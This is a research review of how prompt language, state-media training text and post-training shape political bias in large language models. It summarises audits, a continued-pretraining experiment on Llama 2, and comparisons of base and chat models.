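Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, studied how the model interpreted a text rather than whether it got facts right. In January 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a May 2019 open letter in which Ukrainian civic groups set "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In one conversation in Russian and another in Ukrainian, he asked the model to translate the letter, analyse its political meaning, and describe who had signed it and what they wanted.

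Both replies gave the same basic facts, including that Zelensky won 73% of the vote and that no mass-membership organisations signed the letter, but their judgements differed widely. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" that practised "ideological supervision", and described the letter as a manifesto of limited sovereignty for an elected government. In Ukrainian, it called them a professionalised, pro-Western civic elite and compared them to watchdogs. Smirnov, who treats neither description as neutral, links the first to Russian state narratives about Western-funded organisations and the second to liberal-democratic political science.

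ChatGPT writes both languages fluently and extracted the same facts from the letter each time, so weak comprehension is an unlikely explanation. Chance is harder to rule out, because Smirnov ran one conversation per language and a model can give noticeably different replies to the same prompt. He argues that three prompts per conversation provide several observations, but each reply builds on the ones before it. If the first answer happened to include a hostile word, later answers would probably keep that tone. The translation step adds to this dependence, because the later analysis could draw on a Russian version of the letter in one conversation and a Ukrainian version in the other. Twenty conversations per language, scored by readers who weren't told the original language, would show whether the contrast is typical.

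### A wargame with no common direction

In Chupilkin's data, the three models broadly agree on which languages lean which way. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, found no such agreement when six models played out a diplomatic crisis over an invented dispute at sea, similar to the one between Turkey and Greece, in English and in Turkish. Each model played one actor for five rounds, and there were ten games in each language. GPT-4o then scored every public statement from 0 to 1 for coercive rhetoric, meaning threats and ultimatums.

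| Model | Role resembles | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Russia | 0.445 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | international auditor | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |

Only the changes for Llama-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained statistically significant after a correction for running twelve tests. Llama-4 became more threatening in Turkish, while the other two became less threatening. Ten games per language are enough to detect only large effects, so the small change for GPT-4o doesn't show that it is stable across languages.

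Each model played only one role, so a change in behaviour between languages may come from the role rather than the model. Llama-4 might have threatened more in Turkish because Turkish text describes Greece as hostile. Mehmetcik tested this by predicting a direction of change for each role from how Turkish sources portray its real counterpart. Two predictions fitted the results, three failed and one was too unclear to judge. This is evidence against roles being the only explanation, but swapping the roles between models would have been a much better test. The models also responded to one another, so if Llama-4 made more threats in Turkish, the other five faced a different situation in that language.

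Mehmetcik suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was calmer in Turkish because it kept referring to the law of the sea in its written reasoning. But its role was to uphold that law in both languages, so that alone can't explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 was also so close to the top of the scale in English that it had little room to become more coercive in Turkish.

GPT-4o probably doesn't score Turkish text as more aggressive in general, because then all six models should have scored higher in Turkish, and four scored lower. Human readers haven't checked these scores, though, and GPT-4o could have made subtler errors, such as scoring particular Turkish diplomatic phrases wrongly.

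### Country names in three languages

The largest of these audits, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), found even less sign that models favour a country when prompted in its language. It tested sixteen open-weight models (models anyone can download) on sentences with a gap for a name. One sentence says that X announced an ambitious policy plan, but that its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof. The right label is "not credible", whichever country X is. If a model labels X more favourably when X is Sweden than when X is Algeria, the name alone caused the difference.

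A country's score on each task is an average over about 1,000 sentences. The score for each sentence is the model's score for that country minus the average over all countries, divided by the standard deviation. The four tasks for countries were sentiment, diplomatic credibility, breaches of international law and resilience in humanitarian crises. Across all the models and languages, Sweden scored +0.62, Russia −0.54 and North Korea −1.26.

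Western countries generally came out ahead of non-Western ones in English, Russian and Chinese. Names from Russia and China, including those of politicians and companies, did slightly worse in their own languages than in English. The bias was much larger in English, with an average distance from zero of 0.203, compared with 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues attribute this difference to training that is mostly in English.

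Chupilkin's method would record such a change as a political shift. If a model had the same preferences in two languages but expressed them half as strongly in one, the balance in that language would halve and look more favourable to Russia. The entity audit separates the order of the countries from the size of the differences between them, so the two can't be confused. Native speakers also checked its translations, so poor wording is less likely to cause a shift than in Chupilkin's audit, although some connotations may still differ.

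### Why the audits disagree

The tasks differ in how much room they leave for political judgement. In the entity audit, the sentence contains the answer, and the bias score measures how far a country's name shifts the model's answer away from it. In Chupilkin's audit, nothing in the prompt establishes whether Western sanctions are justified, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Smirnov's open request for an analysis leaves still more room, and the two replies he received contained the same facts but different judgements. The prompt language may matter more when the prompt does less to determine the answer.

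The language of a question should then have little effect on answers about well-documented facts. In an analysis from the European Leadership Network, ChatGPT-5 flatly denied that there were secret US-funded bioweapons labs in Ukraine. Even so, chatbots presented clear facts as a matter of competing perspectives in 5–19% of cases. The airstrikes fit this rule less well, because questions about them also have factual answers. But the airstrikes are obscure, and a model that hasn't learned a firm answer gives whatever answer its training text in that language makes likely.

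Euronews (2026) reports a test in which Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian narratives, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer the questions in English. Differences in refusal between languages couldn't appear in Chupilkin's final data, which contain a score for every statement in every language.

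The wargame measures how coercive a model's tone is, not which country it supports. When Llama-4 became more threatening in Turkish, it was playing the Greek side, so the change didn't favour Turkey's position. Mehmetcik invented the countries so that the models couldn't repeat what they had read about real ones. If language-dependent bias comes from text about real disputes, this should remove much of it. But the real countries were easier to recognise in Turkish, because the briefing called one side's doctrine *Mavi Kıta* ("blue continent"), which is close to Turkey's real *Mavi Vatan* ("blue homeland"). The Turkish games therefore differed from the English ones in their political associations as well as their language.

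The models and languages differ as well. Elbouanani and colleagues used only open-weight models, while Chupilkin used only commercial ones, and no one has run the same models on both tasks. The three languages in Elbouanani's study leave out Ukrainian, which stands furthest from the rest in Chupilkin's results. Ukrainian is more than 25 points from both Russian and Mandarin on his scale. Russian and Mandarin are only 2.25 points apart, so an audit that compared just those two would find almost no effect of language on answers about the war.

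## State media in the training text

Chupilkin's correlations with national opinion do not show how politics gets into a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one possible route in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), from a government's scripts for newspapers, through the web, into a model's training text and then its answers. The paper combines six studies, five on China and a sixth comparing 37 other countries.

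Only one of the six studies changes a model's training text, so only that study provides experimental evidence that state media can shift a model's answers. Two audits vary the prompt language and show that this changes the answers, but they don't show why. The rest look for patterns in existing text, models and countries.

### How much of the text is the state's?

State-coordinated media here means news and study material that a government scripts or curates. Waight and colleagues searched for two collections of it in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from an archive of web pages. The Chinese portion of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. The first collection has 530,694 articles published in Chinese party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, which earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo,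 an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

Web pages rarely copy an article exactly, so they compared runs of five consecutive words. If no run occurs twice in the same text, the similarity score is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the article × runs in the web page)

If an article has 400 runs, a web page has 900, and they share 120, the score is 120/√(400 × 900) = 0.2, the lowest that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One found signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

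About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Pages that mention football or the weather matched at close to that rate, but the rate for pages that mention political leaders or institutions was 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns about Chinese politics in good part from the state's own wording.

Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference, because it counts copied state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text across the web in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

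Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material. Most matches were partial. A page might contain a few official paragraphs among other content, or stock phrases that officials and journalists repeat without being directly told to. The 3.1 million documents contain the state's wording, but the state didn't write all of them. The count also misses some of the state's influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the state scripts, and censorship removes critical text from the web without leaving anything to match.

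### Evidence from memorised phrases

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. A language model can reproduce a small part of its training text almost word for word, mostly passages that appear in it many times. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's ending with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn one ending into the other was less than 40% of the number of characters in the longer ending.

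The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as large as for the general phrases. One state phrase began with a reference to Xi Jinping's thought, and a model completed it exactly, with the party slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds".

The models completed phrases from state media at least as often as general ones, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. Correctly finishing a phrase that can end in only one way is weak evidence that a model memorised it from state media, so Waight and colleagues looked up how the same openings continue in about 9.5 million web documents. Among the openings they found there, 6% of the state ones always continued in the same way, compared with 44% of the general ones.

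A model could still have learned a slogan from a page that only quotes it. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of those too. This makes it likely that whole scripted articles were in the training text. It doesn't show that the articles affected the models' answers about politics, since a model can reproduce a slogan and still generate criticism of the party that wrote it.

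### Training a model on scripted news

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, with and without state media, and compare the answers. That is too expensive, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of a smaller open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions of it, each trained on a different set of Chinese documents:

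- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media

Each version trained on up to 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They then tuned all the copies and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

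After only 6,400 scripted articles, the newly trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. These are the answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese:

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
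| 64,000 unscripted articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

Even ordinary Chinese web pages moved the model towards China's government, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The effect of scripting is the difference between the results for scripted and unscripted news articles. This comparison is fairly good but imperfect, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance" and the articles could cover different events. It also leaves out most of the state's influence on the press, since the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

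The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The score would be 100% even if every answer became only slightly more favourable. Some changes were large, as in the answers about autocracy, but others were small. For example, the original model's answer to whether China's local elections are fair was that they were "to a certain extent", and the answer from the version trained on scripted news left out that qualification.

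Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training didn't just make the model more positive about everything. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

The effect is probably smaller in commercial training than in this experiment. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and recent text tends to influence models more than older text. That phase also included nothing else, whereas in CulturaX the matching documents are scattered among sixty times as many others. Post-training also changes the effect, which was weaker when Waight and colleagues translated the 6,706 instructions into Chinese. This account is therefore compatible with Bladon and Bent's rival one, in which post-training creates the bias, because post-training can strengthen, weaken or replace a political slant from pretraining.

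### Why a shared script matters

Waight and colleagues also asked the model the questions about China in other languages. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, changed the answers most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, less in Korean, and less still in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Answers in English also became more favourable to China, though less than those in Chinese.

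They explain this by the overlap in tokens, or word pieces. The word for China is 中国 in both simplified Chinese and Japanese, so a Japanese question can contain the same tokens as the scripted articles. Training on those articles changed how the model processes the tokens and what it predicts after them, and some of that change carries over to the Japanese question. In traditional Chinese the word is 中國, but many other characters are the same as in simplified Chinese. Korean normally uses its own alphabet, in which the word is 중국.

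Vietnamese has borrowed many words from Chinese but spells them in Latin letters, so the two languages share vocabulary but few tokens. The small effect in Vietnamese suggests that the written form of words matters more than their origin.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the languages differ in more than their scripts. Traditional and simplified Chinese are mostly two ways of writing the same language, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. Llama 2 may also handle some of these languages better than others. Training the model on Chinese articles spelled out in Latin letters would separate the effect of the script from that of the language. Token overlap can't be the only route, because there is also an effect on English. Some of the effect may pass through the middle layers, if these process facts in a form common to all languages, as *Paths Not Taken* proposes.

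Because of this spillover, text written for readers in mainland China can affect answers to people in Taiwan, who use traditional characters. GPT-5.2's answers in Ko's audit show that such text doesn't have to dominate the answers.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media influences commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a rubber stamp. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare the two without knowing which was originally in Chinese.

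The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on average for the 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries. Waight and colleagues registered the design before running the study, which limits their freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

They then tested more models in 2024, with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The difference was larger for each company's more capable model, so poor command of Chinese probably doesn't explain it. Using human ratings to correct for the judges' errors changed the results little.

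Answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more favourable in either language, so the models aren't simply more flattering in Chinese. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This is consistent with the influence of Chinese state media, which tends to cover both governments favourably, but ordinary Chinese writing about them may also be more favourable than English writing.

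The same problem affects the results about China. The audit shows that the prompt language changes the answer, but Chinese and English text differ in more than the amount of state-scripted news. Chinese authors may view their country more warmly than foreigners do, censors remove criticism, and English-language newspapers may be unusually critical of China. A chat model may also adapt its answers to where the user seems to live. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news can produce such a difference, but nobody has measured how much of the difference in commercial models comes from it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

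The questions are also about how good or legitimate a government is. They don't cover its disputes with other countries, so these studies don't test whether a model that answers more favourably about the Communist Party in Chinese also favours China's claim to the Spratly Islands more, though that might be expected.

### What people ask in practice

Researchers' questions can be more pointed than those of ordinary users, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions from real users. They used 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese than in English.

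In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 29 users wanted information or an opinion, and 46 wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, often for school or work. Any slant in that writing can reach people who never used the chatbot. However, only an estimated 1.7% of the conversations in Chinese are political. WildChat's users may also not represent ChatGPT's users in general, because they agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, and some of them account for many conversations.

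### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Most Turkmen text, for instance, probably comes from Turkmenistan, so its government strongly influences the Turkmen text that models are trained on. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, covering the country's leaders, institutions and political system. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which a higher score means a freer press.

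The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be somewhat more critical in the national language. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and also when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

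This evidence is correlational, and weak comprehension could produce a similar pattern, as it could in Chupilkin's audit. Suppose a model's English answers are critical of Turkmenistan's government and favourable to Iceland's. If the model writes vaguely in both Turkmen and Icelandic, its Turkmen answer will look more favourable than the English one, and its Icelandic answer will look less favourable. The difference between the local-language and English answers would then correlate with press freedom even if state media had no effect.

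In a check designed for another purpose, Waight and colleagues asked models about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, but models still favoured China somewhat more in the languages of less free countries. Friendly coverage of China in those countries' newspapers could explain this. Vague answers in those languages could too, if the English answers about China were harsh.

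Weak comprehension is less likely to be the whole explanation because the researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, and because the group with the least press freedom includes India, Vietnam and Turkey, whose main languages all have plenty of text online. Comparing only languages with similar amounts of training text would be a stronger test.

The 70% rule also leaves out languages that several countries share, such as Russian, Arabic and French, so the study can't explain Chupilkin's result for Russian. It suggests that a government has the most influence where a language has little text and few speakers abroad. Institutions with no interest in propaganda may influence models in a similar way. In a smaller test with national vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies do.

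### The replication on current models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, all now well behind the best models. Messing, a co-author of the paper, led a replication on current models and published it on a companion website. The replication repeats the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the comparison between countries.

Every current model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, less press freedom went with more favourable answers in the national language (a correlation of −0.89). This correlation, like Chupilkin's weaker ones, doesn't establish the cause.

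Memorisation changed the most. Current models complete distinctive state media phrases far more often than older models did. This doesn't necessarily mean that developers now use more state media, because larger models memorise more of everything. General web text is a better comparison, and current models still complete state media phrases at least as often as general ones.

Messing also finds that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese. This is less certain than the finding that the gap persists, because the judges changed too, so the difference between the old and new percentages may partly reflect the new judges. In the paper, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the companion website, the judge is now a panel of six models from different developers, which is less likely to favor one company's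 style.

To detect bias that is the same in both languages, the replication also ranks nine models against one another. Its method, which *Cross-Model Audit* explains, gives each model in each language a strength s, chosen to fit the judges' decisions as well as possible:

probability that A's answer is judged more favourable than B's = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B a strength of 1, judges should prefer A's answer 75% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Messing found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in its English answers. In the original study, an older DeepSeek model, R1, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

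This bias in DeepSeek may come from its training text, deliberate tuning or Chinese regulation, and the ranking can't separate these causes. If a model's answers differ between languages, a developer could remove the difference by having the model translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues note that this would hide the influence of state media without removing it.

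The replication didn't include the pretraining experiment, so the direct evidence that scripted news changes a model's answers still comes only from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

### Why chatbots can still reject false stories

A test from the summer of 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. NewsGuard then put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots, all with web access.

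On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the premise. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

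These results are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, who found models less favourable to China's government in English than in Chinese. NPR and NewsGuard asked only in English, and a chatbot could debunk every story in that language while still praising the government more in Chinese.

The questions also differed. NPR asked about facts, such as whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, and counted correct answers. Waight and colleagues asked for judgements, such as whether a leader has done more good than harm, and counted which of two answers was more favourable. A model can reject a government's invented stories and still describe its leaders in that government's terms, and a more favourable answer can also be accurate.

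Web access matters too. The stories were only a few months old, so the chatbots could look up recent reports and fact-checks instead of relying on their training. This helps only if the search finds good sources. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Li and colleagues' experiment with state media showed the same risk in a more extreme form.

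Part of NPR's report supports the idea that training text shapes political answers. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that models may answer such questions much better once their training text includes fact-checking articles. Fact-checkers publish far more in some languages than in others, so a chatbot that corrects a false story in English may repeat it in a language where nobody has debunked it. Asking the chatbots the same 30 questions in Russian, Chinese and Persian would test this.

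## Base and chat models compared

Waight and colleagues changed a model's training text and gave every copy the same post-training. In May 2026, Bladon and Bent instead compared base models with the chat models built from them. Both models in a pair shared the same pretraining text, so any difference had to come from what happened after pretraining.

Four of the seven model pairs come from Chinese companies: Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), GLM 4 (Zhipu), Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) and Yi 1.5 (01.AI). The others are Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and two American models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4. All have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

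### From a scenario to a score

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries in conflict, ranging from border skirmishes to export controls. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela take turns in the two roles, making 28 pairs.

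The model must say which country acted more justifiably, A or B. The score is the log-odds of its answer, averaged over both ways of assigning the countries. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Country A | Country B | log P(A) − log P(B) | In favour of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Japan | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Japan | China | −1.0 | +1.0 |

China's score is the average, +1.5. Averaging cancels a tendency to pick the letter A or to side with the country whose airspace the aircraft entered. As a further precaution, each type of scenario has one version in which the first country is the aggressor and one in which it is the defender.

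Each scenario also comes with the opposite question, which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then choose the other country, so the score should change sign. If the sign stays the same, the model is probably reacting to the wording. Bladon and Bent kept only the 31 scenarios in which the sign changed in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language.

This filter may make preferences look stronger than they are across all 79 scenarios, because it selects those on which models' preferences are consistent. It has no obvious bias towards chat models over base models, though, and the results hardly depend on the cut-off. With a limit of 50%, 75 scenarios pass and every effect keeps its direction.

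### Seven shifts, but one clear preference for China

These are the scores for China in English. A positive number favours China.

| Model | Maker's country | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
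| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen's base model is close to neutral, while its chat model favours China by about 18 to 1. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21. Bladon and Bent describe the shift as 18-fold, but 18 is the odds after post-training. No other chat model clearly favours China; Baichuan's +0.17 is too small to distinguish from zero.

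Six of the seven families, all but Yi, moved towards what Bladon and Bent regard as the maker's side, which is towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125), so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032.

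Both tests include GLM, although Bladon and Bent exclude it when they call the base models neutral. Its base model behaves so differently from the other six that they suspect it had already seen instruction-style data. Without GLM, the same tests give p = 0.22 and about 0.07.

"The maker's side" also overstates what the Western models do, because post-training moved them away from China but not clearly towards their makers' own countries. They lean against China most when the other country is Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when it is the United States. If the American models had learned to favour their own country, the lean should be strongest in the American pairings. Mistral's chat model even disfavours France in English, with a score of −1.46.

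Qwen's preference for China also depends on the opposing country. It is +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, but only +1.11 against Venezuela and +0.78 against Indonesia. The score varies by type of scenario as well, from +0.54 on technology export controls to +4.95 on sovereignty.

Larger audits of chat models have not found that geopolitical bias follows the developer's country. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help someone reduce the power of a person or group from the United States or one of its allies, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's country.

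In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. On the 2,104 that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) voted in favour, GPT-5 supported 96.1% and the Chinese model DeepSeek only 36.1%. Many of these resolutions endorse principles that are hard to reject, such as the right to food, so GPT-5's votes don't make it pro-Russian. Still, the results show that it is risky to guess a model's position from the country where it was developed.

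The maker's country has a clearer influence on subjects that China's government censors. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that Chinese models refused far more of 145 political questions than foreign models did, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. Bladon and Bent's scenarios exclude Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so they probably miss the topics on which Chinese companies shape their models most.

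### What happens when the model explains itself

Bladon and Bent also let each chat model write one or two sentences of reasoning before it chose. With reasoning, Qwen's score for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Qwen actually chose China and the other country almost equally often, because it tended to pick option B regardless of the country. A user reading Qwen's answers would see much less favour for China than the forced choice suggests.

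Reasoning strengthened the lean in two other models, from −1.01 to −4.65 in Gemma and from −0.10 to −2.47 in GLM. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen still leaned towards China after explaining its answers. The base models didn't take this version of the test, so the results don't show how much post-training changed reasoned answers.

Even the forced-choice scores needed correcting for how each model begins an answer. GLM's chat model always starts with a line break and Yi's often starts with a bracket, so neither puts much probability on starting with A or B. Bladon and Bent supplied the line break or bracket, then measured the probability of A or B coming next. Without this correction, Yi's chat model would have scored −0.22 instead of −0.72, and post-training would have seemed to move it towards China.

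The chat models' prompts also included a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives. This had little effect in Qwen and Mistral, the two models checked, where using the same prompt for the base and chat versions changed the measured shift by at most about 0.3.

### Are the base models really neutral?

The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* makes a strong claim about where the bias comes from. That claim rests on the near-zero scores of base models, but a model can score near zero without being neutral.

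Mistral's base model almost never gives the required answer of A or B, so its score is not evidence of neutrality. Excluding GLM's unusual base model as well leaves five base models, which put at least 99% of their probability on A or B.

However, a base model might answer in the right form without using the scenario. It might have learned from exam papers that a letter comes next, then choose the letter with little regard to which country shot down the other's aircraft. Averaging over both assignments of the countries to the two roles would then give a score near zero, even if the model wrote very one-sided text about China in other settings.

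Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal, but argue that the test can detect a preference in the Qwen family because it finds a large one in the chat model. This shows only that the test works on the chat model. A better check would be to ask a base model questions with a right answer, such as which country lost an aircraft, in the same format. If it answered those correctly and still showed no preference between countries, the evidence that it is neutral would be much stronger.

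### What the prompt language adds

The title's second claim is that the prompt language amplifies the bias that post-training creates. If so, switching the prompt from English to Chinese should change a chat model's score more than its base model's. The table gives each model's change in favour of China after this switch.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Yi 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
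| Llama 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| GLM 4 | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.13 | −0.99 |

On average, the chat models moved towards China by only 0.20 more than the base models, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.66). Chinese prompts shifted some chat models a lot, but in different directions. Martorell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured refusals in eight languages, with large differences within each model that mostly cancelled out across models.

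All seven base models moved towards China in Chinese, by 0.32 on average. If the directions were random, all seven would agree less than 2% of the time. The results aren't fully independent, because the models were tested on the same translations and their training texts probably overlap. The shift exists before post-training, which suggests that some of the language-dependent bias comes from pretraining or from the translations themselves.

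Qwen favours China most in English (+2.91), less in Chinese (+1.92) and least in French (about +0.9). This order fits post-training better than Chinese text as the main source of the preference, because a preference absorbed mainly from Chinese text should be strongest in Chinese. Bladon and Bent suggest that the score is already too high for Chinese to raise it further. But log-odds have no upper limit, Qwen scores above +4 against several countries, and a ceiling wouldn't explain why the score is lower in Chinese than in English.

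The best evidence for amplification comes from Mistral, the only French model. Its score for France rises from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, the largest such change among the seven models. Bladon and Bent call this the only case of a chat model favouring France, but in their own figures for French prompts, five others also have positive scores, and Gemma's +0.57 is higher than Mistral's. Mistral's two scores are also hard to compare, because the model put 9% of its probability on A or B in English and 60% in French.

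### The scenario's language and the question's language

A prompt in this test has two parts, the scenario and the question about it. Bladon and Bent put each part in English or Chinese separately, which gives four combinations. These are the scores for China:

| Scenario | Question | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 | +2.40 |
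| Chinese | English | −0.03 | +2.52 |
| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

They conclude that the language of the scenario causes the effect and the language of the question does not. The scores support a weaker conclusion. For Mistral, writing the scenario in Chinese removes the whole lean against China, and writing the question in Chinese as well has no further effect. But a question in Chinese after a scenario in English also removes almost two-thirds of the lean. For Qwen, the language of the question matters slightly more than that of the scenario, and the two effects are additive.

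Users may ask a question in English about a document written in Chinese. In the experiments with retrieved Wikipedia passages, the language of the documents could affect the answer more than the language of the question did, and Mistral's scores are consistent with this. An audit that translates only the question may therefore underestimate how much language affects a model's answers.

The Chinese scenarios differ from the English ones in style as well as language. Claude, Anthropic's model, translated them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and wrote the French versions in the style of the news agency AFP. A scenario that reads like a Xinhua report might lead a model to continue it from Xinhua's perspective. Testing Chinese versions written in the style of a Taiwanese newspaper would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the Xinhua style.

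### Invented countries and an instruction to be neutral

A model might favour China because its training data included particular information about China's conduct. To test this, Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with eight invented ones. Four names suggest a culture: Zhaodong (Chinese), Bretherland (English-speaking), Al-Nuriyah (Arabic) and Korvachev (Slavic). The other four, such as Terluna, were not meant to suggest any.

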